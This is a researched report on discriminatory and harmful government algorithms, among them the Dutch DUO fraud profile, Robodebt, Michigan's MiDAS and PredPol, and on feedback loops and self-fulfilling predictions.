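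The 2019 results show that a single ratio can mislead. By then, most recipients were vocational students, because the government had replaced the grant with a loan for new students in higher education. Students with a non-European background were 0.9 times as likely to get a high-risk score but 3.6 times as likely to be selected for a check. Many of them had been born abroad and had parents whose address DUO did not know, so they scored 0, which lowered the first ratio. Among students with a known risk, 48% of those with a non-European background were high risk, compared with 34% of everyone else.

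### Whether the profile worked

DUO's defenders can point to the audit's 2014 figures, in which DUO established misuse in about 60% of its visits to students with a non-European background and about 16% of its visits to everyone else. If DUO had been picking those students on weak grounds, we would expect its visits to them to find misuse less often than its other visits.

Algorithm Audit attributes the large share of non-European students among the established cases mainly to excessive checking. More visits would explain a higher number of cases, but not a higher rate per visit. The rate could reflect a real difference in misuse among the students selected, since staff may have had better clues about some students than others. It could also reflect DUO's weak standard of proof, under which a neighbour's failure to recognise a student could count against them. The audit could not examine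 whether the visits themselves were biased.

Appeals suggest that many findings were wrong. According to the 2023 press investigation, DUO accused almost 10,000 students over a decade. Of more than 6,000 who objected, one in five succeeded, and students won about a quarter of nearly 1,500 court cases. Random checks could have shown whether misuse differed between groups, but DUO's random samples from 2014 and 2017 were too small to do so.

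Algorithm Audit's earlier report, *Kwantitatieve en kwalitatieve analyse CUB-proces*, had called the profile effective and simple. The profile may well have helped DUO find misuse, but its legality also depends on whether DUO needed to treat people differently to find it.

### Discrimination through neutral factors

A rule discriminates indirectly if it disadvantages a protected group without mentioning that group and without justification. Holstege and colleagues give the example of a Spanish pension scheme that treated part-time workers less favourably. More than 80% of part-time workers in Spain were women, and in 2012 the EU's highest court found that the scheme indirectly discriminated against women. A government can justify such a rule if the rule has a legitimate aim and its means are appropriate and necessary.

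DUO had a legitimate aim but little evidence to support its selection method. In November 2024 the Dutch data protection authority found that the agency had based its criteria on "experience and common sense", according to DataGuidance. Because the criteria had no objective justification, the authority considered the use of the algorithm discriminatory, which made it unlawful, according to Computable. PwC, the consultancy that conducted the ministry's inquiry, had also found that parts of the selection model lacked a sound basis and that DUO had maintained them poorly, according to another answer to the Tweede Kamer.

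The authority's chair, Aleid Wolfsen, said that DUO had overlooked the problem at first because people tend to associate discrimination with categories such as origin or religion (reported by Privacy Web). Leaving ethnicity out of the formula did not prevent the problem, and it made the problem harder to notice because DUO had no data on origin with which to check its results.

Amnesty International argues that the profile also discriminated by social and economic position, because it automatically gave vocational students more points. The government has not explicitly accepted this. After 2015, when DUO's checks came to focus on vocational students, the agency considered changing the profile but kept it, including the higher factor for the two lowest levels.

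The government apologised in March 2024 for indirect discrimination. One former student told Amnesty International that an apology would not bring back the years lost to the dispute. In October, a district court annulled a decision against one student because DUO had selected that student using a discriminatory profile. In November, the minister announced that DUO would reverse all decisions based on the profile and repay the students. Holstege and colleagues put the cost of the compensation plan at €61 million.

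### Looking for bias without data on origin

Most organisations can't ask a national statistics office to match their records. European privacy law also restricts the collection of data on ethnicity, even to test a model for bias. Holstege and colleagues used DUO's records to try out a method that needs no such data.

Their software starts with all students in one group and repeatedly splits the group in which high-risk scores vary most. Each split puts together students with similar education, age and distance. The researchers set aside a fifth of the students and used them only to test whether the final groups really differed. Without this step, the software could find differences that were due to chance, because it searches for groups that look different.

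| Group found by the software | Scored as high risk | Estimated share with a non-European background |
|---|---|---|
| All at university, mostly far from their parents | 3% | 10% |
| Mostly in higher professional education | 19% | 17% |
| More often in vocational education and close to their parents | 50% | 41% |

The researchers added the last column from the national statistics after the search, to check whether the groups matched a known pattern of disadvantage, and they did.

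This is encouraging, but DUO's profile was an easy test. The software grouped students by the same three factors that determined the score, so it mostly reproduced a rule that anyone could read in the points table. An auditor would still need to know that vocational students who live near their parents often have a non-European background. The researchers accept that the tool can't establish discrimination and describe it as a starting point for human experts. The tool would be more useful for a model with hundreds of inputs, where nobody can see in advance who gets high scores.

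### Rotterdam's 315 inputs

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used such a model, built with gradient-boosted trees, to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients for fraud investigations. Lighthouse Reports, a nonprofit newsroom, and the magazine WIRED obtained the model and its training data and reconstructed how it worked in *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023).

Its 315 inputs included age, gender, family situation and command of Dutch, as well as caseworkers' impressions of people. The trees were trained on the results of past investigations, so their target depended on whom the city had investigated and what its investigators had counted as a violation.

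The reporters changed one characteristic at a time and recorded the effect on the score. Women, parents and people with weak Dutch tended to get higher scores. In Rotterdam's model, the effect of weak Dutch could depend on a person's age, family and address, so the reporters had to run the model on many profiles. With DUO's formula, a reader can find the effect of vocational education by looking up one factor.

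Having more inputs also made proxies harder to remove. DUO could have cut most of its profile's bias by dropping or changing two factors. If Rotterdam had deleted language test results, the trees could still have recovered much of the same information from other inputs about language, education and work.

### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam set out to avoid these problems. Its model, Smart Check, screened new applications for welfare and flagged those that seemed to need investigation. It used 15 inputs, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefit claims, and left out nationality and gender. The city chose a model that adds up a separate contribution from each input, so a caseworker could see why an application had a high score.

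According to a 2025 joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, the first version wrongly flagged applicants with a migration background more often than others when the city tested it on past cases. The difference shrank after the developers gave some past cases more weight in training.

The city then tried the model on real applications in 2023. This time it was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women. Smart Check also did no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation, and the city abandoned it.

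Reweighting had corrected the imbalance in the old cases, but the new applicants were different people. Chance may also explain part of the reversal, because a short pilot produces few confirmed errors in each group. A larger trial could have been more reliable, but it would have exposed more applicants to a model that had shown no advantage over the existing process.

### What complexity changed

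| | DUO | Rotterdam | Amsterdam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 3 | 315 | 15 |
| Source of the weights | Officials' experience | Past investigations | Past investigations, reweighted |
| Who got more high scores or wrongful flags | Students with a non-European background | Women, parents and people with weak Dutch | Migrants at first, then Dutch nationals and women |
| Use | About 11 years | About 4 years | A pilot |

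Complexity made a model harder to inspect once somebody had obtained it. DUO's profile used education, age band and distance band, which allow 180 combinations, so Statistics Netherlands could report the make-up of nearly every type of student in it. A model with 315 inputs has too many combinations for such a table.

DUO's profile was the easiest of the three to understand, but its simplicity did not lead to earlier discovery, and it lasted the longest. Amnesty International found that between 2010 and 2023, DUO's own employees and others raised concerns about discrimination, which the agency did not investigate properly. A student could have checked the formula with a calculator, but DUO told students little about it, so they and their lawyers could not easily challenge it.

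Amsterdam found its model's problems quickly because it tested for them and ran a pilot. It could have tested and piloted Rotterdam's trees too, though explaining the results would have taken more work. DUO could have requested national statistics years earlier. In all three cases, no one could have found the bias from the formula alone, without also knowing which groups got high scores.

The table shows that a government can discriminate for a decade with a formula so simple that, as Amnesty International notes, it is unclear whether the EU's AI Act would cover it. Three systems are too few to show the general effect of complexity. The table is also not a basis for ranking them by fairness, because they covered different people and their reviewers measured bias differently.

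### The childcare-benefits scandal

The best-known Dutch scandal involved a fourth system. In 2013 the tax authority introduced a risk model for childcare benefits that used non-Dutch nationality as a criterion, which Amnesty International considers direct discrimination. The model also had a self-learning element that led it to focus on lower-income households. It influenced whom officials investigated, but harsh recovery rules caused much of the harm. Officials could demand a whole year's benefit back over a small mistake or a missing document, so parents who had committed no fraud could face ruin. A fairer model would have spread the investigations more evenly, while milder rules would have protected every family the authority investigated. The scandal affected tens of thousands of people and led the government to resign in January 2021.

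### The advice to stop profiling

The scandal also led parliament to ask for a commission on discrimination. In May 2026 that commission, the Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme, published *Principes voor profilering*, which advises the government to stop its current data-driven profiling and prevent its further spread. It recommends checking people at random or checking everyone instead. If the government continues to profile, it should show in advance that a system has no direct or indirect discriminatory effects, and keep monitoring it.

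The commission argues that random checks are fairer and more transparent, and that agencies often have no good evidence that profiling works better. *State Commission*, an article in the Dutch university magazine Cursor, adds that random checks reduce the risk of expensive compensation, and that the commission criticised DUO for not looking properly at alternatives to its algorithm.

Random checks would have caught less misuse and led to more visits to students who had done nothing wrong. Suppose that 5% of students in every group misuse the grant. If DUO had made its 2,810 visits in 2014 at random, it would have found about 140 cases instead of 1,240, and visits to students who had done nothing wrong would have risen from 1,570 to about 2,670. Of these, visits to students with a non-European background would have fallen from about 710 to about 590, while visits to other students would have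 risen from about 860 to 2,080.

On these assumptions, random selection would treat the groups equally mainly by sending inspectors to many more innocent students from the majority. That may be worth it, because people accept an occasional check more easily when everyone has the same chance of being checked. But the harm also depends on what the check involves. After the scandal, DUO began a pilot in which some students could send documents before a visit and might then avoid it. This would help innocent students under either method of selection.

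The government has not followed the commission's advice so far. In June 2026, member of parliament Beckerman (2026) asked it in *Motie van het lid Beckerman* to carry out the recommendations, and a letter to the Tweede Kamer (2026) promised a response together with the reply to the commission's final report. DUO is developing a new system to detect misuse of the grant. Cursor reports that education minister Rianne Letschert has said independent reviewers will examine the system before DUO uses it.

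## Robodebt and the automation of an averaging rule

DUO's score put students on a list, and an inspector visited them before the agency took back any money. In the scheme that came to be known as Robodebt, Australia's Department of Human Services automated an even simpler rule and treated its results as debts. From 2015 to 2019, the department spread people's past earnings evenly over the year and compared these averages with the income they had reported while on benefits. It treated the difference as undeclared income and demanded repayment of the benefits that this income would have cancelled.

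The rule is a division and a subtraction, with no part fitted to data, so it is about as simple as a model can be. The government used it to unlawfully claim at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, according to Federal Court judge Beach (2026) in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*.

### How averaging created debts

Australian income support depends on what a person earns each fortnight, so someone who loses a well-paid job can still get help in the weeks that follow. The tax office's records are much less detailed, because they show what an employer paid someone over a period the employer specified, which could be the whole financial year.

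The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how the scheme combined the two sets of records. The software divided the year's income by the number of fortnights, then subtracted what the person had reported for each one. If anything was left over, the department asked the person to show that they had not under-reported, and demanded the money back if they failed to do so.

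Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses the job, and spends the next 13 on benefit with no earnings, which they report correctly. Their income for the year is A$26,000, and averaging assigns A$1,000 to every fortnight. An invented income test withdraws 50 cents of benefit for each dollar earned above A$100. The result is:

false debt = 13 × 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$5,850

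The scheme could also add a 10% penalty, bringing the demand to A$6,435, even though this person owes nothing. Other people with the same annual income might owe a little or a lot.

| Earnings and benefits during the year | True overpayment | Debt from averaging |
|---|---|---|
| A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then on benefit with no earnings | A$0 | A$5,850 |
| A$1,800 a fortnight for half the year, then on benefit with A$200 a fortnight that they did not report | A$650 | A$5,850 |
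| A$1,000 a fortnight all year, on benefit throughout, with none of it reported | A$11,700 | A$11,700 |

Averaging gives the right answer only for the person with steady earnings. The tax record is the same A$26,000 in all three rows, so no model, however complex, could distinguish these people using that record alone. A machine learning model with more data might have been better at predicting who had under-reported, which could have helped staff choose files to check. But the law requires the department to use a person's actual income in each fortnight, and even a good prediction is not evidence of that income.

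The dates mattered as much as the arithmetic, because the department often averaged income over the period the employer had named. If the employer in the example had given the correct dates, the software would have assigned A$2,000 to each of the 13 working fortnights and nothing to the others, and there would have been no debt. An employer who put down the whole year to save time could therefore lead the department to demand thousands of dollars from a former employee several years later.

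### What automation changed

Before Robodebt, the department had matched tax and benefit records for years, and its staff had sometimes averaged income. According to the overview by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), which appears in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. They read the file, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, required the employer to provide more exact pay details. They averaged income only in limited circumstances, often after the recipient had agreed that the average matched their real earnings.

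| | Before the scheme | Under Robodebt |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | About 20,000 files a year | 20,000 letters a week from September 2016 |
| Basis for a debt | Pay details from the recipient or employer | Averaged tax data, unless the recipient supplied something better |
| Who had to find the evidence | A compliance officer | The recipient |
| Period covered | One year at a time | Several years, going back about five |

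The predicted savings depended on keeping staff out of the process. The department left its compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. It wrote to former recipients at addresses that could be years out of date, and in the 2015 pilots only about 40% of people made contact. When someone did not respond, the new rules allowed the department to average their income and claim a debt.

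Replying could be just as risky, because the letter asked people to confirm their employer and annual earnings without warning them that the department would then average the total. Many confirmed it because it was correct. By 27 January 2017, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, 76% of everyone who had gone through the online system. To dispute a debt, they might need payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months. The debt notices did not explain the calculation, so the rule, like DUO's, was opaque to the people it affected.

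Deployment autonomy was therefore very high, especially for people who never replied. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* reports the commission's conclusion that removing the human element from the scheme was "a key factor in the harm it did". But involving staff was not enough to prevent false debts. In 2015 the department also ran a manual version, in which staff handled the cases but still relied on tax data to raise a debt when a person did not reply. After the online system failed, the department brought in large numbers of temporary workers to deal with enquiries, and averaging continued.

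Recipients were better protected before the scheme because officers had to find out what a person had earned before claiming a debt. Automation made it easy to skip that step. The department was now sending as many letters each week as the number of files its officers used to review each year, so investigating every case the old way would have taken roughly fifty times as much work.

### Four years of warnings

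Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, the department's policy partner, advised it in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. In February 2015 officials told ministers that the plan would need new legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet a few weeks later did not mention averaging and stated that no legislation was needed.

By January 2017 newspapers were running many stories about false debts. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, examined the scheme and reported in April that it raised accurate debts based on the available information. Members of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals disagreed, and set aside some debts because an average could not prove what someone had earned. The department corrected those cases and carried on with the rest. It could do this quietly because the tribunal did not publish its first-level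 decisions.

Two recipients then took the government to the Federal Court. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General advised that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without further evidence of steady earnings, and in November the government stopped relying on averaging alone. The commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" and referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission.

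In March 2026 the anti-corruption body found that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a manager in the Department of Human Services, had intentionally misled officials who were preparing the 2015 proposal. Serena Wilson, of the Department of Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The anti-corruption body found no corrupt conduct by the other four, including Scott Morrison, the minister who had approved the plan's development. It did not refer anyone for prosecution, because key admissions made during its investigation are not admissible in criminal proceedings.

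### Refunds and compensation

The government had recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 people, an average of nearly A$2,000 each. In 2020 it announced that it would refund this money and cancel the unpaid debts. Ministers had expected the budget package that included the scheme to save A$1.7 billion over five years. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) reports that the scheme cost the government A$565 million instead.

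These sums measure debts that had no lawful basis, but those debts were not necessarily false. Some recipients had been overpaid, but averaging could not establish who they were or how much they owed. The sums also leave out the worst harm. Beach refers to many documented cases of people whose deaths were connected to a debt claim.

The Federal Court approved a first settlement of about A$112 million in 2021. The commission later published thousands of documents, and claimants used them to argue that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. In 2025 the government agreed to a second settlement of up to A$548.5 million, which the court approved on 23 June 2026. Of that amount, A$475 million is for compensation and the rest is for legal and administrative costs.

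About 125,000 people have registered for a share of the settlement, according to SBS. Those who had repaid money can take a fixed A$1,750, and most others can take A$1,000 if they show that the debt claim caused them a loss. Anyone with a larger loss can ask for an individual assessment, which allows up to A$50,000 for psychiatric illness. People whose debts came from income details they supplied themselves get nothing, because those debts were not based on averaging. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, fixed payments are expected between October 2026 and March 2027, and individual payments are expected to start in mid-2028.

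### Michigan's MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency automated a similar rule slightly earlier. From October 2013 to August 2015, its MiDAS software (Michigan Integrated Data Automated System) looked for discrepancies between claimants' and employers' records and issued findings of fraud. A 2019 appeals court opinion in vLex says MiDAS spread a worker's earnings evenly over a three-month quarter and automatically recorded fraud if the worker had reported no income for any week in that quarter. MiDAS also recorded fraud when a worker didn't return a questionnaire, according to Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023). The state could then take the person's wages and tax refunds. Charette's *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* reports penalties of 400% of the disputed amount.

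The agency later reviewed 62,784 findings that nobody had appealed. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Talent Investment Agency, 2017) reports that the agency reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings the computer had made alone and 44% of the 22,589 that also involved an investigator. An initial review had found an error rate of 93%, according to Michigan Public's *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* (2017). In most of the reversed cases, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud, so these figures are error rates for fraud accusations, not for overpayments. The state set out to refund US$20.8 million. In January 2024 a court approved a further US$20 million settlement covering about 3,000 people, according to Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated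 System Finally Settled* (2024).

### Whether the models were to blame

Many people would object that neither case is really about models. RMIT's *Robodebt Royal Commission final report is handed down* quotes the researcher Nataliya Ilyushina, who argues that the machine did not fail and that people misjudged what it could do. Much of the Australian evidence supports this view. The software divided correctly, but officials had a plan and legal advice against it, and some of them misled the people who were supposed to check the plan. The same averages had done much less damage when officers used them sparingly and investigated discrepancies themselves.

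But the averaging rule also contained a factual assumption, that people earn the same amount in every fortnight of the period. This is a poor assumption about people who claim benefits between jobs, and the department could have tested it. Its officers had already obtained detailed pay records for many of the files they reviewed each year. The department could have applied the rule to a few hundred of those files and counted how often it produced a debt for someone who owed nothing. This is ordinary validation, of the kind hospitals needed for Epic's sepsis model. Instead, the department launched the online system nationally without properly evaluating its pilots.

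Michigan's results also show that the rule did harm even when people were involved. By May 2017 the agency had reversed 6,872 findings that had some staff involvement, and 72% of those reversals concerned wages that it had averaged over a quarter, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). The reversal rate in cases with an investigator was 44%, which is very high for accusations of fraud but lower than the 85% in cases without one. The difference suggests that staff prevented some false accusations, but it is weak evidence because the cases that reached an investigator may have been different from the start.

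The objection is partly right, but it doesn't support complexity-based oversight. If the harm came from weak legal authority, missing evidence and a reversed burden of proof, a regulator would learn almost nothing about the danger by counting a model's parameters. A neural network that estimated each fortnight's income from the same tax records would have had the same legal defect, and a tribunal would have had more trouble exposing it.

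The objection is a better argument against expecting too much from any new law. Robodebt was already unlawful, yet it ran for four years. Officials who misled the Ombudsman might well have misled an AI regulator too. But a duty to publish the rule and test it before use would have made the problem harder to hide, because outsiders could have repeated the calculation without relying on officials' accounts.

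### Australia's unfinished reforms

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automation in public services. Under this framework, agencies would tell people when they use automated decisions, explain in plain language how the process works, and offer a clear way to seek review. They would also make business rules and algorithms available to independent experts. The Commission also recommended a body with the power to audit automated decisions. These recommendations would apply equally to an averaging rule and a neural network.

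Parliament has not enacted the framework. The Australian Government accepted the commission's recommendations, some only in principle. The Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025) summarises a public consultation that ended in January 2025. Eighteen months later, the government listed the framework among its AI safety priorities and said the Attorney-General would lead its development, according to Pollock's *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies* (2026).

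On 7 September 2026 the independent member of parliament Kate Chaney introduced a bill to do this sooner. According to OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), agencies would have to assess the risks before automating significant administrative actions, notify the people affected and give them meaningful explanations. Staff would need to be able to override high-risk systems, and the Ombudsman could audit them. The bill would apply when automation has significant consequences for people, much like the European limits on fully automated decisions. It was still before parliament in late November, and private members' bills rarely pass without government support.

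OPC's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), from the office that drafts federal bills, states that a system needs express authority in legislation to make an administrative decision under an act. It also lists "a large volume of inaccurate decisions made in a short period" among the risks. This guidance would offer some protection if officials disclosed their plans honestly. In 2015 the proposal to Cabinet left out averaging, so ministers who read it had no reason to ask whether averaging was lawful.

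The legal scholar Carney argues in *Access to Welfare Justice After the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the reforms protect individual rights better but do little about the structural causes of such schemes. One of these causes is probably the pressure to save money, since the department designed Robodebt around the savings it had promised.

Agencies continue to automate. Kate Chaney MP's *Safeguards are urgently needed to prevent a Robodebt repeat* (2026) warns of new tools in aged care and disability support whose results staff have little power to override. In October 2026 the government confirmed that it would resume some of its most severe automated welfare penalties (Brookes, *'Flawed and dangerous' welfare compliance reboot*, 2026). It had begun suspending them more than two years earlier because of software errors and failures to apply social security policy. The responsible department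 says it is changing the software and improving staff training, but welfare advocates say it has not shown how it fixed the unlawful decisions.

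## Predictions that change the outcomes they predict

Robodebt's averages misstated wages that people had already earned, so anyone with the payslips could show the error. A forecast is harder to check once an institution acts on it, because the action can change what happens next or what gets recorded. Police who follow a crime forecast find crime in the places they patrol, and doctors who follow a poor prognosis may withhold the treatment that would have proved it wrong. In both cases, later data can seem to confirm a prediction that did harm.

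### PredPol's formula

Professors at the University of California, Los Angeles, developed the patrol software PredPol and released it in 2011. According to The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021), PredPol uses only the type, place and time of past crimes. For each police shift, it marks 500-by-500-foot boxes on a map, and the company advises officers to spend their free time during the shift there.

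The model comes from research on earthquakes and treats each crime as a shock that may have aftershocks nearby. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, give its formula for the crime rate in one area:

rate = μ + the sum, over past crimes there, of θ × ω × e^(−ω × days since the crime)

Here μ is the area's background rate, θ is the number of further crimes that each crime sets off on average, and ω controls how quickly the effect fades. If μ is 0.05 burglaries a day, θ is 0.3 and ω is 0.1, a burglary yesterday raises today's forecast by 0.027, or about half, to 0.077. After 30 days, the same burglary adds almost nothing.

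The formula counts every recorded crime the same way, whether a victim phoned the police or an officer found it on patrol. If the software sent the officer there, its earlier forecast helped raise the next one.

### Drug crime in Oakland

Testing for this problem requires a measure of crime that does not come from the police. Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, estimated drug use in Oakland, California, by combining a national health survey with a synthetic population that matched the city's demographics. They found that drug use was fairly even across the city, but two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the rest.

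They then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the city's drug-crime records for each day of 2011. It would have directed police to Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was about the same in both groups. The simulated patrols did not change the records, so this result involves no feedback. It shows only that the algorithm reproduced a bias already in the records.

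To test for feedback, Lum and Isaac assumed that police find 20% more crime in the areas the software targets, and they added those crimes to the data. The forecasts for the targeted areas then diverged steadily from those for other areas. Because the 20% was assumed, the simulation shows how a feedback loop would develop if patrols found more crime, but it doesn't measure how much more they find.

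### Two districts and one officer

Ensign and colleagues showed that a loop can arise even if officers are unbiased and start with fair data. Their model has two districts, one officer and an urn that contains a colored ball for each recorded crime. Each day the officer draws a ball, patrols the district of that color and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of the same color goes in. Nobody records any crime in the other district that day.

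Suppose that a patrol has a 10% chance of finding a crime in district A and an 11% chance in district B. Allocating patrols in proportion to crime would send 52.4% of them to B. In the model, B's share tends toward 100%, because B gains from both its slightly higher crime rate and the extra patrols that its extra records bring. When B gets the daily patrol 60% of the time, the officer finds a crime in A on 4% of days (0.4 × 10%) and in B on 6.6% of days (0.6 × 11%). B therefore supplies 62% of the new records, and its share of patrols rises further.

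If the two districts have equal crime rates, the split settles at a level that depends on the starting records and early luck. An urn that starts with one ball of each color is equally likely to end up at any split.

The proof concerns the long run, which can be very long. The table starts with 50 records for each district and ignores chance.

| B's share of records and patrols | Total records needed to reach it |
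|---|---|
| 50% | 100 |
| 52.4%, the correct share | About 270 |
| 60% | About 7,200 |
| 67% | About 154,000 |

A single officer would need about 4,000 years to reach the last row. The loop runs much faster if old records expire. In their experiments, Ensign and colleagues gave each ball a 1% chance of disappearing each day, to imitate PredPol's limited memory. With that rule, the urn in this example shrinks to about ten balls, each new ball counts for much more, and B reaches 67% in under three years. Chance also matters more in such a small urn and could send nearly all the patrols to A.

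The feedback loop also speeds up when officers find crime more often. Ensign and colleagues used estimates of daily drug crime for the two Oakland districts with the most records, where the correct split of patrols was 57 to 43. Over 1,000 simulated days, the urn model ended up assigning every patrol to the first district.

### Crimes that victims report

The runaway result assumes that all records come from patrols. In practice, many come from victims, who can call the police wherever the patrols are. Ensign and colleagues give a formula for mixed data, which produces these results for the districts with rates of 10% and 11%:

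| Weight of victims' reports in the data | Long-run share of patrols sent to B |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| One tenth | 62% |
| Half | 54% |
| All | 52.4% |

With half the weight on victims' reports, the loop has almost no effect in this example. The distortion is larger when crime rates differ more.

This supports the company's main defense. After the Oakland study, PredPol's chief executive, Brian MacDonald, told Mic that the company did not predict drug crimes because police can enforce drug laws selectively (*(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*). In 2021 he told The Markup that the company used crimes reported "by the victims themselves" and that it advised against including offenses that depend on officers' discretion.

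That advice did not keep out all police-generated data. The Markup learned from experts and police that the automatic data feeds included incidents reported by officers. It also found that four agencies had used the software to predict drug crimes. MacDonald replied that agencies decide for themselves which crimes to add.

Lum gives another answer in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*. She says that the Oakland data were also crime reports, including incidents that led to no arrest, and that people in different neighborhoods report crime at different rates. Reporting rates do differ, but that is a different problem. If victims in one district report only half of their burglaries, the forecast there will be too low, but if the reporting rate stays the same, the forecast will not keep falling.

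Changing the model does not solve the reporting problem either. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of Bogotá by Akpinar and colleagues in which districts with low reporting rates got too few predicted hot spots. This happened with both a moving average and a more elaborate model from the same family as PredPol's.

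### Correcting the records

Ensign and colleagues propose a remedy that changes the data but not the software. When a patrol finds a crime, the police discard the record with a probability equal to the share of patrols that go to that district. If 90% of patrols go to A, the police discard about 90% of the records of crimes that patrols find there and about 10% of those from patrols in B. They keep all reports from victims.

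If x is the share of patrols sent to A, the expected numbers of new records per day are:

A: x × 10% × (1 − x)
B: (1 − x) × 11% × x

Both lines contain x × (1 − x), so the records grow in the ratio 10 to 11 whatever the current split. The method also helped when the team simulated PredPol itself on the Oakland data. The uncorrected forecasts fluctuated wildly from run to run, while the corrected ones were still very noisy but stayed around the right split.

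The correction depends on patrols finding crime in proportion to how much there is. If officers search twice as many people per hour in A as in B, A will seem to have more drug crime even after the police discard records. Ensign and colleagues accept that their solution might then fail. They also assume that victims' reports follow the true crime rate, and they tested only pairs of districts.

### A simpler map in Baltimore

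A police department could drop PredPol and go back to an ordinary hot-spot map, which shows the smoothed density of past crimes and ignores when they happened. Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days of both methods in Baltimore, under eight combinations of crime type, number of officers and reporting rate. They tested two versions of the map, one using the latest month of crimes and the other using at least a year of them.

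PredPol detected the most crime on average in seven of the eight settings, and in five it had the smallest gap between the average police shares of Black and white neighborhoods. But patrols became more unequally distributed across neighborhoods over time in all eight settings with PredPol, in six with the one-month map, and in three with the map that used a longer history. The simpler method was therefore subject to the same feedback loop, at a speed that depended partly on how much history the map used.

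The direction of the bias depended on which crimes the data included. When the team gave PredPol only aggravated assaults, patrols shifted toward Black neighborhoods, but with all crimes they shifted toward white neighborhoods in most settings. The simulation is better evidence about how the methods behave than about what happened in Baltimore, because it treated the city's crime database as a complete record of crime, used one reporting rate for every neighborhood and assumed that patrols deter no one.

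### What police records show

The results for Oakland, the urn model and Baltimore come from proofs or simulations. Measuring a feedback loop in the field would take years of data on where officers went, what they found and how the forecasts changed. The Markup obtained 5.9 million PredPol predictions for 38 agencies, but only one agency supplied more than a few days of patrol data.

The available field data do not show a feedback loop. The Markup (2021) examined arrest records released by 11 police departments and found that arrest rates in predicted areas were the same whether or not the software had predicted a crime that day. Patrols may have found nothing extra, or officers may have ignored the predictions. PredPol's founders ran an experiment in Los Angeles that compared the software's hot spots with those chosen by human analysts. According to The Markup's *Does Predictive Police Technology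 Contribute to Bias* (2020), members of minorities made up about the same share of arrests under both methods, but officers made more arrests in the software's hot spots. The founders attributed the extra arrests to better forecasts. A loop would also need extra arrests to start, and comparing arrests from day to day can't show whether one followed.

The agency with usable patrol data was in Plainfield, New Jersey. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) compared 23,631 predictions from 2018 with crime reports, and fewer than 100 of them (under 0.5%) matched a reported crime in type, place and shift. The company, by then called Geolitica, did not respond to the findings.

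This figure makes the software look worse than it was, because the software issued 80 predictions a day in a town with about one relevant crime a day. Even if every crime had matched one prediction, the success rate would have been about 1.4%. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) also gives a more useful figure, which is that the predictions anticipated 34 of 336 relevant crimes, or 10%. That is still poor, and The Markup judged it only slightly better than throwing darts at a map.

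The Plainfield case is evidence about the software's accuracy but not about feedback, because the software had almost no chance to influence the town's records. Officials said they had never used it to direct patrols, and officers visited only 129 of the predicted locations, by coincidence. The lack of use also made the accuracy test cleaner, because a patrol that deters a robbery makes a correct forecast look wrong.

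### A harmful model whose score improves

A medical prediction can also change the outcome it predicts in a way that makes a harmful model look better. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with radiotherapy for advanced cancer. A hospital treats everyone but wants to spare some patients the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumor growth rate, then treats only patients with a good prognosis. Patients with fast-growing tumors have the worse prognosis, but their tumors respond better to radiotherapy.

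In an invented example, a hospital has 500 patients with slow-growing tumors and 500 with fast-growing ones. With radiotherapy, 60% of patients with slow-growing tumors and 40% of those with fast-growing tumors survive for six months. Without it, the survival rate is still 60% for slow-growing tumors but falls to 20% for fast-growing ones. The hospital gives radiotherapy to anyone whose predicted chance of survival is above 50%.

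| | Hospital treats everyone | Hospital follows the model |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors with slow tumors | 300 of 500 | 300 of 500 |
| Survivors with fast tumors | 200 of 500 | 100 of 500 |
| Sensitivity (survivors with a good prognosis) | 300 of 500, or 60% | 300 of 400, or 75% |
| Specificity (deaths with a poor prognosis) | 300 of 500, or 60% | 400 of 600, or 67% |
| AUROC | 0.60 | 0.71 |

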